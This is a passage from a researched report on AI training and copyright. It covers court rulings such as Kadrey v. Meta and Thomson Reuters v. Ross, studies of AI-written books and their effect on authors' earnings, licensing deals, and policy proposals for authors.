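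This part of his reasoning is harder to dispute than the comparison with schoolchildren. A copyright owner could in principle charge for almost any use, including a quotation in a review. If losing that fee were enough to make a use unfair, very little would be fair use. Authors reply that the loss is real because some companies already pay for training licences, but this does not settle whether the law entitles them to the money.

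### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, took the argument about competition much more seriously. On 25 June 2025 he decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a lawsuit that thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had brought against Meta for training its Llama models on their books. The case involved 666 books, according to PPC Land. Chhabria began his order by observing that AI companies had been "unable to resist the temptation" to use copyrighted material.

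Like Alsup, Chhabria found the training highly transformative. *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* (Chauvet and Lam, 2025) explained that the plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm. Chhabria also agreed with Alsup that authors have no right to a market in training licences.

He disagreed with Alsup about market dilution, the argument that AI-written books harm authors by competing with their books, even when they copy nothing word for word. Publishers Weekly quoted his warning that generative AI could "flood the market with endless amounts of images, songs, articles, books, and more". He thought well-known authors might not lose sales, but that AI-written books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". He also criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because teaching a child to write does not give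 one person the means to generate countless competing works.

Meta won anyway. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own request for judgment, and Chhabria found that they had brought "no meaningful evidence" of it (quoted in Sookman, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025), he said their lawyers had left him "no choice".

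Bartz, Graeber and Johnson argued that AI would flood the market with competing works, but their judge thought such competition legally irrelevant. A different judge, hearing other authors' suit against Meta, thought it could be decisive, but those authors hardly argued the point.

Chhabria wrote that future plaintiffs "will often win" if they have better evidence about the market. That encouraged authors, but ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) pointed out that his comments on how most cases will end were dicta, remarks that a judge does not need to decide the case and that are not binding. His decision covers only the thirteen authors who sued, so others can still sue Meta.

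Chhabria expected the worst harm to fall on new writers, who have few sales to lose and may never learn why readers did not find them. This creates a practical difficulty even for a judge who agrees with him. Bartz and Graeber are bestselling authors who can attract attention to a lawsuit, but by Chhabria's reasoning their sales may be the least affected.

### Anthropic's reading of the outcome

The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* quotes a longer statement from Aparna Sridhar, the Anthropic lawyer who told NPR that training on books is fair use. She called Alsup's decision a landmark and said it "remains the law today".

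She was right that the decision stands. Nobody has overturned it, and neither the settlement nor the dismissal of the suit withdrew it. Lawyers for other AI companies can cite it, and judges may find it persuasive.

But "the law" overstates one trial judge's ruling. Federal trial judges do not bind other courts, or even other judges on their own court. Chhabria, a colleague of Alsup's, rejected part of his reasoning two days after Alsup ruled. Sridhar also left out a condition that mattered to Alsup, that no infringing text had reached users.

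A ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit would carry much more weight, because it would bind every federal trial court in California and several other western states. The settlement ended the authors' chance to appeal there, but it also removed the risk that they would lose.

The question can still reach the Ninth Circuit through another lawsuit. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that similar cases against Meta, Google and OpenAI were continuing.

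### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

An appeals court on the other side of the country has now ruled on AI training, but in a case with very different facts. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued a start-up called Ross Intelligence in 2020. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions, to train a search engine for lawyers. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Bartz's lawyers had cited his decision to Alsup.

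On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that this was the first decision on AI training by a US appeals court. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

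Ross argued that it had only trained a system on the headnotes, not republished them. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quoted the judges as answering that training was "an intermediate step" in building a legal research platform. They considered the use "minimally transformative at best". Ross had weakened its position at the hearing in June, when, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler, it conceded that its product and Westlaw's were the same to a user "at some level".

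Alsup treated training as a transformative use in itself, while the Third Circuit also considered the product that the training was for. Novelists could use the Third Circuit's reasoning to argue that training Claude is an intermediate step towards selling a service that writes fiction.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that its case is different. Ross's search engine did the same job as Westlaw, so a lawyer who subscribed to one had less need for the other. Claude does many jobs, and few people use it instead of buying *The Lost Night*. The Third Circuit ruled against a company that set out to replace the product it had copied, which is a narrower idea than market dilution. Alsup had already distinguished Bibas's ruling on similar grounds, because Ross had not built generative AI, which writes new content.

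Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the Third Circuit itself pointed out that difference, but that copyright lawyers still expected its reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) took the same view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders.

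Not all authors' groups welcome the decision. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen called it a "disservice to fair use". He also thought the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

In April 2026 the same court held that fair use probably allowed UpCodes, a website, to republish copyrighted building standards that governments had made part of the law. The law firm Sterne Kessler noted that the owner of the standards had failed to prove harm to its market. Future AI cases in the Third Circuit may also depend on evidence of market harm.

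### What the law allows in December 2026

Copyright law is the same across the United States, but courts can disagree about how fair use applies until the Supreme Court settles the matter. These are the rulings described above and the courts that must follow them:

| What the company did | Ruling | Decided by | Courts that must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a generative model on books, with no infringing output alleged | Fair use | Alsup, California | None |
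| Bought printed books, scanned them and discarded the paper | Fair use | Alsup, California | None |
| Kept a permanent library of pirated books | Not fair use | Alsup, California | None |
| Trained Llama on thirteen authors' books | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm | Chhabria, California | None |
| Trained a competing search engine on Westlaw's headnotes | Not fair use | Third Circuit | Federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands |

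A company that buys a printed book, scans it, discards the paper and trains a model on the text can therefore cite a court decision that allows each step, but another judge could disagree. Its position is strongest if it does not share the scans and stops the model from reproducing the books.

An author who sues an AI company for training on books it bought must persuade the judge to disagree with Judge Alsup's ruling. Judge Chhabria's order offers the clearest argument for doing so, but the author would need to show that AI-written books are taking sales from books written by people.

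## What is the evidence that AI threatens writers' livelihoods?

Some people consider $3,100 a title small given the threat from AI, and researchers have documented part of that threat. Readers often like short AI-written passages at least as much as those by trained writers, and AI-written books now take a noticeable share of self-published fiction sales. There is much less evidence that AI has already reduced book authors' earnings, and most of it comes from authors' own reports.

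### Can AI write as well as professionals?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), the most detailed test so far, compared 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes with the AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models imitated award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers and models received the same 20 samples of the author's work, description of the author's style, and outline of the new passage.

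In a second round, the researchers bought e-books of the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training the finished model further on that author's books alone. They excluded the passages that the writers had to imitate from this training.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees compared passages in pairs, one by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For some pairs, the judges chose the better-written passage, and for others, the one closer to the original author's style. The table shows how often they chose AI. The figures in its first column are calculated from the odds ratios that the researchers published.

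| Judges and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

Trained writers clearly disliked ordinary AI prose, but general readers, who buy most books, thought it slightly better written than human writing. Both groups preferred AI prose after the models were fine-tuned, partly because it contained fewer clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, recognised 97 percent of the ordinary AI passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones.

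The fine-tuned models won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors. They did about as well for authors with few books as for authors with many, so having published little doesn't protect a writer. The median cost per author was $81, which included generating 100,000 words of raw text. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a readable novel, which could cost far more than generating the text.

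The experiment is good evidence about passages but weaker evidence about books. A 450-word passage does not need a plot or characters who stay consistent for 300 pages. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which few novelists do for a living, and they worked from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned models had everything the author had published. The results therefore show that AI can outperform a skilled imitator of Atwood, which is easier than writing better than Atwood herself. However, the models date from 2024, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones.

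Because the researchers had bought the books, an end to piracy would not have prevented the experiment.

Nobody has independently repeated the whole experiment. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same contest again, with 131 general readers, and adds interviews with 21 of the writers. Some lost confidence in their own taste when they learned they had preferred the AI passages. The paper's percentages for trained writers are more extreme, with 82.7 percent for human writing before the AI was fine-tuned and 62 percent for AI afterward. A majority vote of the three trained judges on each pair would give about the same percentages.

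The closest thing to an outside check is a New York Times quiz from March 2026. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. FlowingData (2026), a statistics blog, objected that the passages were short and isolated, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers "for now". The readers also chose to take the quiz, so they may not resemble book buyers in general.

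In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read offered another explanation for such results. He cited a 2024 poetry study in which people correctly guessed whether a person or an AI had written a poem only 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The study suggested that non-experts preferred the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to understand. This is a fair criticism of the quizzes as tests of literary merit, but it offers authors little reassurance, because readers buy books that are easy to read.

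Telling readers that a story is by an AI may not lower their opinion of it, so it is unclear whether they would avoid AI books if they knew what they were buying. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested this with two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. They told some readers that the author was a person and others that it was an AI, and gave a third group no author. Among the 254 readers in the final sample, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 for stories credited to a person and 4.52 for those credited to an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers did think the stories credited to a person had taken longer to write, typically 148 minutes against 6.

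The sample was too small to detect a modest penalty for AI, and readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend stories labelled as AI. Reading 200 free words is also different from paying for a novel. But the result gives authors some reason to doubt that labels alone would protect their sales.

### Are AI-written books crowding the market?

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month until the middle of 2022 to more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It detected almost no AI text in books released before 2023, but the share of new books with some AI text reached 30 percent in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025.

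The growth in new books varies by category. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the busiest month of 2025 with the busiest month of 2022 in each of Amazon's categories. New travel books increased about ninefold and self-help books more than fivefold. Romance roughly tripled, and so did mysteries and thrillers, the category in which Bartz writes. General literature and fiction grew by only about 30 percent.

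A more recent count comes from Originality.AI, another maker of detection software. *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the company had examined more than 2,000 religion books published on Amazon over twelve months and flagged 63 percent as probably AI-written. The company benefits from alarming results, but this one is close to the economists' figure. Amazon limits self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, which hardly restricts anyone who writes their own books. It also requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company, but it doesn't pass that information on to shoppers.

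Most books with AI text find few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales. Within the same category and month of release, books with AI text received about 61 percent fewer ratings on average than other books. Much of this gap exists because newcomers and authors with a weak record are more likely to use AI. When the economists compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

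A flood of unread books would not hurt anyone's sales much, and Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that it had. The number of human-written books and the ratings each could expect stayed about the same. Authors who were already publishing before language models appeared released more books from 2024 onwards. According to the abstract of the paper's latest version, now titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), these authors kept up their output of books without AI, so the increase must come from books that contain it.

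Readers gained a little from the wider choice. In May 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books had raised the benefit readers get from new books, beyond what they pay for them, by about 7 percent in 2025. In the first version of the paper, from January, they had expected a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the large drop shows how much these estimates depend on the method.

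### Do the new books take money from authors?

In July 2026, the three researchers behind the style experiment and Xinyue Liu reached a gloomier conclusion in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu et al., 2026). They studied 14,419 self-published e-books in popular genres such as romance, crime and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They checked the full text of every book with Pangram and matched each book to its daily Amazon sales. One of the five biggest publishers supplied the sales data, and publishers have an interest in showing that AI harms the market.

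A fifth of the books had "substantial" AI text, meaning that Pangram flagged more than 25 percent of the text. Around their release, these books accounted for 12.1 percent of sales and 11.3 percent of revenue, so they sold worse than average. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. Some reached the top of their genres. The most successful took in $643,000 from 80,431 sales, before Amazon's commission.

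The researchers also reported that the number of books selling in a quarter had grown 19.2-fold while revenue had grown only 8.9-fold, which means revenue per book fell by more than half. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter, while many were two or three years old by 2026. Books usually sell best when they are new, so revenue per book would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had used AI.

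A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers compared what books released in 2023 and 2025 each earned from advance orders and their first 90 days on sale. Even among books with no AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genre groups. It rose by 35 percent in the group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI had arrived latest and spread least. A market-wide slump would not explain that exception.

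This is the best evidence so far that AI books take money from human authors, but it is not proof. The genres differ in many ways besides AI, and a single exception among eight could have other causes. Revenue per book also rose between 2023 and 2024, when AI books were already multiplying. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their comparisons "associational", meaning that AI and lower revenue appeared together without proof that one caused the other.

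The researchers also found that in the months and genres with the fewest AI books, books with no AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places in the sample, compared with about 63 percent where AI books were most common. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the drop is expected: a group that makes up less of the catalogue will normally hold fewer of the top places.

The group with no detected AI text may not be entirely human-written either. An earlier version of Pangram missed nearly all the passages produced by fine-tuned models in the 2025 experiment. If some successful novelists use such models, the researchers will have counted their books as human and underestimated AI's share of sales.

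They also looked for rare phrases, meaning wording found in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. These phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 top-earning books with none. The result fits authors' suspicion that AI books succeed by recycling human ones, but it does not show that a model copied any particular book. Bestsellers without AI text also reused far more of these phrases than prize-winning literary novels did.

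The two research teams measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings for every kind of e-book, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured earnings from self-published genre fiction, which is probably the most exposed part of the market. A book can attract as many ratings as before and still earn less if its price falls.

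Neither team measured the income of a typical member of the settlement class. The books on the Works List came out by 2022, mostly from publishing houses, while only about 0.3 percent of the books in the sales study came from traditional publishers. The economists' finding about established authors is more relevant to the class, but it concerns how many books those authors release, and an author might publish more because each book earns less.

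### Are writers already losing income?

The largest recent survey devoted to novelists is British. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a study by Clementine Collett, who surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025. Nine in ten had traditional publishers, so they resemble the settlement class more than the self-published authors in the sales data do. Their answers about the present were much less bleak than their answers about the future:

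- 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income.
- 85 percent expected it to reduce their income in future.
- 51 percent thought it likely that AI would eventually replace their work as fiction writers entirely.

The 39 percent includes novelists who lost other work that helps pay for their writing, even if their books sell as well as ever. Collett said most authors cannot live on novels alone and rely on jobs such as copywriting and translation, which she said were "rapidly drying up". The figure also doesn't measure the size of each loss, so losing £100 counts as much as losing half a year's income.

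Novelists who worry about AI also had more reason than others to answer the survey. That could have raised all three percentages, and with only 258 respondents, it would not take many people. But a writer may have lost sales to AI without knowing it. Judge Chhabria had made a similar point about new authors whom readers never discover.

Pan Macmillan responded to the survey by telling its authors and illustrators that it understood their fears. In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Lloyd, the company's head of AI, referred to "the potential for income displacement", which describes a possible loss rather than one already under way.

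Writers for hire seem to have felt the effects earlier. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its 12,500 members and other authors and received 787 replies. According to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024), 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators had already lost work to generative AI. Novelists were mostly worried about the future. Among fiction writers, 65 percent expected AI to reduce their income, as did 57 percent of non-fiction writers. The percentages are rough because so few people replied, and translators who had lost work were probably more likely to respond.

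This difference makes sense because a company that commissions a product description or a translated manual needs usable text and seldom cares who wrote it. If a model can produce the text for almost nothing, the job disappears. A reader who wants the next Andrea Bartz thriller can get it only from her, but may have less time for it after buying AI-written thrillers. Many authors do both kinds of work, so AI can threaten their living without affecting their books. Graeber, who spoke of jobs he had turned down during the lawsuit, is one of them, since he is also a journalist.

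Larger surveys often mix these occupations. In early 2026 the Society of Authors and four other British organisations published a report based on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. The report covers illustrators, musicians, performers and photographers as well as authors, so its large sample is only weak evidence about novelists. The organisations were also campaigning for the British government to regulate generative AI, and argued that creators' jobs are at serious risk unless it does, Publishers Weekly reported.

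Even when writers have lost income, AI may not be the cause. Another British report of 2026 examined AI together with Brexit and the cost of living. The New Publishing Standard, a trade blog, called it "better at describing distress than diagnosing its causes". Surveys that ask writers whether AI has reduced their income have the same weakness, because few freelancers know why a client stopped hiring them.

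Income figures from before and after language models arrived would be more useful than opinions. The Authors Guild's median incomes and the £7,000 median that the University of Cambridge quotes for British authors are both for 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. These figures can serve as a baseline for measuring a fall in income, but they can't show whether one has happened.

### Writers who gain from AI

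Some established authors use AI to write. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them entirely self-published, in which 45 percent used AI to help with their work. They also cite a November 2025 survey in which 61 percent of writers, but only 42 percent of fiction authors, used it. Self-Publishing Advice reported on a survey with the same 61 percent figure, in which 92 percent of AI users felt more productive and 59 percent thought AI improved their work. Only 3 percent of non-users considered AI good for the profession.

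Authors who feel more productive with AI don't necessarily earn more. In the sales study, 824 authors had released at least one book with substantial AI text, and only 311 published more books a month afterwards. Some of those who persisted did very well. One pen name took in $1.7 million from eight titles before Amazon's commission, but most books with substantial AI text sold very few copies.

In Collett's survey, a third of the novelists used AI, mainly for tasks such as looking up information, but 97 percent of all those surveyed felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels. A novelist can therefore save time with AI and still fear competition from it, as many authors in the settlement may.

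### What is measured and what is expected

Researchers have measured which short passages readers prefer, the growth in new e-books, and the rising share of self-published fiction sales going to books with AI text. They also found that revenue per book fell in most popular genres, but they have not shown that AI caused the fall. The large losses that many authors fear, including the replacement of novelists, are still predictions.

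Recent trends give those predictions some support. AI books are catching up with human ones in the ratings they attract, and their share of sales was still growing in 2026. Tracy Chevalier, who wrote *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, told the University of Cambridge that publishers driven by profit would almost inevitably turn to AI novels if those were cheaper to produce. So far, at least one large publisher, Hachette, has done the opposite. In March 2026 it cancelled the US release of the horror novel *Shy Girl* after its author, Mia Ballard, was accused of using AI, which she denied.

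The next large survey may not settle the question. Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff.com plan to publish the results of their *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026) in early 2027. They are asking journalists, copywriters and technical writers as well as authors, and anyone with the link can take part, so the people who care most about AI are again the most likely to answer.

No one has yet measured how much income writers lose to AI, so the settlement money can only be compared with a hypothetical loss. A full-time author earning the Authors Guild's median book income would lose about $1,000 a year if AI cut that income by a tenth. A shared payment of about $1,590 for one title would cover that loss for 19 months.

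## What do authors want beyond the settlement?

Above all, authors want AI companies to ask permission and pay before they train on books. The Authors Guild thinks licences can achieve this. Bartz has proposed an international treaty, and a few objectors asked the court to make Anthropic credit its sources or delete its models. Other writers want new laws or labels for books written by people. Licensing is the furthest along, because some authors already earn money from it.

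### How licensing would work

Umair Kazi, the Guild's policy director, gave Veltman two arguments for licences. A licence makes training lawful however the courts rule on fair use, and its terms can restrict what a chatbot does with a book. An author could allow training, for example, but forbid summaries and sequels.

Kazi's second argument matters because a contract can protect more than copyright does. A novelist can't sue over an imitation of their style if it copies no text, but a company that wants a licence can still promise to block such imitations. The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing*, a guide for writers, suggests conditions on summaries, outlines for sequels and requests to write in an author's voice. The Guild wants authors to decide on licences title by title, and to be free to refuse altogether.

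But the promise binds only the company that makes it. A thriller writer who licenses a book on strict terms still faces competition from every other company's models, and a model can learn to write thrillers without that book. The Guild expects licensed AI services to replace unlicensed ones, as licensed music services replaced Napster. The comparison is shaky, because Napster's users copied whole songs and most AI-written books do not copy anyone's text. Licences would probably do more to pay authors than to reduce the competition Bartz fears.

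Kazi conceded that deals are "still rare" because the big AI companies are all in litigation over training. Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026) quotes Publishers Weekly, which in September counted at least 15 lawsuits by authors and about ten by publishers. A company that buys licences can also give the people suing it evidence that a licensing market exists. In October the Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief against OpenAI arguing that "robust licensing markets" for AI training already exist and that courts should count the harm to those markets.

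### Prices so far

In 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the five biggest US publishers to reveal an AI training deal. It asked thousands of non-fiction authors for permission to license their books to an AI company, which Publishers Weekly (2025) named as Microsoft. According to Fortune (2024), the licence would last up to three years. The AI company would pay $5,000 a title, split evenly between the author and HarperCollins.

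According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the contract barred the AI system from outputting more than 200 consecutive words or 5 percent of a book's text, and the buyer promised not to take text from pirate sites. The Guild praised HarperCollins for asking each author for permission but objected to the equal split, since it believes training rights belong to authors. It recommends that authors get 75 to 80 percent for training-only licences, which would have been up to $4,000 in this deal.

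Arcadia Publishing, which specialises in local history, paid much less. The Romance Studio's *Arcadia Publishing Strikes Controversial AI Deal, Offers Authors Payment and Opt-Out Option*, which relies on a report in Slate, says most authors received $340 a book and one received $205. Arcadia told authors that their contracts already let it license the books, but they could opt out of this deal. Authors who missed the message were therefore included, unlike those who missed HarperCollins's request.

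| Source of the money | Author's payment per title | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins licence | $2,500 | Training for up to three years |
| Anthropic settlement, shared equally with a publisher | About $1,590 | Release from claims over past conduct |
| Arcadia licence | $340 for most authors | Training |

The HarperCollins licence pays more than one and a half times as much as a shared settlement payment, and the author may be able to sell another licence when it expires. Spread over three years, it comes to about $833 a year, or 8 percent of the median full-time author's book income. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild told Publishers Weekly (2024) that for an author with ten titles, $2,500 each was "meaningful money". She had earlier doubted that training deals could pay enough to interest authors.

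Some publishers earn far more from licensing than any author could. Wiley reported $49 million from AI deals in its 2026 financial year, and its partners include Anthropic. The figure doesn't show how much authors received. The Authors Guild has complained that some academic presses offer authors only 25 percent.

Authors who don't want a publisher to negotiate for them can list their books on a marketplace such as Created by Humans and choose which uses to allow. Friedman reported that authors keep 80 percent of the proceeds and that a training licence covers a single model, but that nobody yet knew what a book might earn. According to Poets & Writers' *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off*, Created by Humans negotiates on authors' behalf, and they can refuse any contract it proposes.

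Susan Orlean, one of the authors suing AI developers, also supports the marketplace. In Alabama Public Radio's *Major authors hope new AI licensing site will help them keep control* (2025), she said she wanted to give permission, be paid and know how her work was being used. Some other supporters have money at stake. KnowledgeWorks Global reported that Walter Isaacson and Douglas Preston are investors in the marketplace. The Authors Guild receives 1 percent of the fees of authors it brings in, which it says covers its costs, and Rasenberger sits on the marketplace's advisory board.

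### Why would a company pay?

If Alsup was right, a company can legally buy a used paperback for a few dollars, scan it and train on it. Licensing all 482,460 books in the settlement at HarperCollins's price would cost about $2.4 billion for three years. Buying used copies at $10 each would cost less than $5 million, plus the cost of scanning.

A licence protects a company if Alsup turns out to be wrong, and in November *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) described the question as still unsettled. But at $5,000, the licence costs nearly seven times the most common court award of $750, so as insurance it makes sense only for a company that fears much larger awards or an order to stop using its model.

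AI companies may also want to license books because it is convenient. Trip Adler founded Created by Humans, a business that depends on AI companies accepting this argument. He told Publishers Weekly that licensed books would let them move faster and give them curated, legally sound data. In Fast Company Middle East's *This startup is trying to make peace between AI companies and creatives*, he said these companies cannot negotiate "one million contracts with authors".

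Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026), whose law firm, Cowan DeBaets, helped coordinate authors and publishers in the Anthropic case, argue in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that marketplaces of this kind make it harder for developers to claim that licensing is impossible. But Alsup and Chhabria both held that authors have no legal right to the market for training licences, so a company can admit that licensing is possible and still decline to pay.

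Companies have a better reason to pay for uses the training ruling doesn't cover, such as letting users ask questions about a particular book or read long extracts from it. On 27 August 2026 Google introduced a feature of this kind. *Expert Intelligence* (Johnson and Houghteling, 2026) presented it as a way to add purchased e-books to Gemini Notebook, Google's AI research tool, where readers can ask questions about a book or make quizzes from it. *La nueva herramienta de IA de Google consigue el beneplácito* (Militot, 2026) reported that the answers come from the book itself, not from training data, and that more than 100,000 titles were available at launch.

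The feature might increase sales, because readers must buy the book first. Rasenberger and the head of Penguin Random House both welcomed it. It is less useful to Bartz, who writes thrillers, since most of the titles are non-fiction and few readers need to ask questions about a thriller. HarperCollins also chose non-fiction for its training deal. Created by Humans plans a licence for sequels and alternative endings, which would suit novelists better, but had not launched it when Poets & Writers described the plan.

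### Bartz's treaty

Licences and lawsuits in the United States may have little effect on companies elsewhere. Bartz told Veltman that the only solution that made sense to her was an international "non-proliferation agreement". She did not explain how it would work. Under the nuclear treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and inspectors check their nuclear material. Under a similar agreement, governments would presumably promise to stop companies from training AI on books without permission, and allow inspections of the training data.

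Dale Nelson, the copyright lawyer whom Veltman interviewed, said enforcing authors' rights in China "would be very difficult" because the government there largely controls what companies such as DeepSeek do. A treaty could help if the Chinese government wanted to comply, but pirated books would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium, because a collection fits on a few hard drives and a company can delete it once the model is trained.

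Distillation, in which a company sends huge numbers of questions to a stronger model, such as Claude, and trains its own model on the answers, makes the problem worse. Veltman reported that Chinese companies often do this instead of training directly on pirated books. The new model may pick up some of what Claude learned from novels even though its developer never copied one. Unless the answers reproduce passages from a book, its author may have no copyright claim, even in an American court. A treaty that covered only copies of books would not cover distillation.

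Governments would also have to agree on what to forbid. The main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, already requires its members, including China and the United States, to protect each other's authors, but it allows national exceptions. Japan has one that permits most copying for machine learning. American negotiators would be asking other countries to ban a practice that a judge in San Francisco has called fair use. Bartz is probably right that national rules are not enough, but the United States would need to settle its own position before pursuing her treaty.

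### Credit for sources and deletion of models

Some objectors wanted more than money. Story and Burke-Garcia proposed licensing schemes, Stewart wanted Claude to credit its sources, and Hale wanted Anthropic to delete its models. Judge Martínez-Olguín turned them down, but authors could still pursue these ideas elsewhere.

Crediting sources is practical when an AI system looks up a text before it answers, as Google's feature does. It is much harder when the answer comes from training, because a sentence may draw on patterns from millions of texts and there is no record of which ones mattered. Developers could name every book in the training data, but readers still wouldn't know whose work had shaped a given answer.

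Deletion has some legal basis, since US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but an author would have to show that the model itself was such a copy. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised the plaintiffs' books and still found the training fair, so Hale's proposal would require a different ruling. A judge might also hesitate to destroy a model with millions of users over some of the books in its training data, when money could compensate their authors.

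### Laws on consent and disclosure

In March 2026, visitors to the London Book Fair carried copies of *Don't Steal This Book*, whose pages are empty except for the names of thousands of authors, including Kazuo Ishiguro and Richard Osman. Currier (2026) quoted a Financial Times article that called the book a protest against technology companies' theft of creative work. In Literary Hub's *Why Are Publishers Suing Big Tech With One Hand and Embracing AI* (2026), Maris Kreizman complained that AI companies now claim that using whole books is fair use, whereas Macmillan's lawyers had made her get permission for the television images in a humorous book, at a cost of about $50,000.

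Two bills introduced in the US Senate in July 2025 would help authors. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue a company that trained on their copyrighted work without their express consent. Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand a developer's training records if they had good reason to think it had used their work. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

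A consent law would give authors what most of them are asking for, but some copyright owners are very hard to find. Tens of thousands of books in the Anthropic settlement went unclaimed, even though about $3,000 a book was on offer and more than 170 publishers had supplied contact details. A company asking permission would have less to offer and would have to leave such books out. Authors also rely on fair use when they quote other people's work, so a law that narrowed it too far could hurt them. Authors Alliance criticised the Third Circuit's decision partly because it wants to keep fair use broad.

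Disclosure is a more modest demand, and some laws already require it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and honor copyright owners' opt-outs. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires a summary that states whether the data includes copyrighted material. Authors have good reason to want more openness, since Bartz had to learn about her own novel from a magazine's database.

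An author may still not be able to tell from a summary whether a company used a particular book. The TRAIN Act would do more, because training records could show which files went into which models, which the Anthropic case did not resolve. Under the European opt-out, an author can mark an official e-book as off limits, but a pirated copy may not carry the notice.

### Labels for human-written books

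The Authors Guild also wants readers to know whether a person wrote the book they are buying. In its annual report, the Guild said that readers of how-to, self-help and genre fiction must now be "very careful" because AI generates so many of these books (Authors Guild, 2026). It campaigns for labels on AI-generated content and offers a Human Authored mark to writers who do their own writing. The Guild doesn't object to authors using AI as a tool.

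That makes it hard to decide which books deserve the mark. In Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026), the publishing journalist Jane Friedman said publishers and agents were struggling with "what percentage of AI assistance crosses the line". Some of the British novelists in Clementine Collett's survey used AI to look up facts, and few readers would call a novel machine-written for that reason. A novel is harder to classify if AI drafted every chapter and the writer then rewrote them all.

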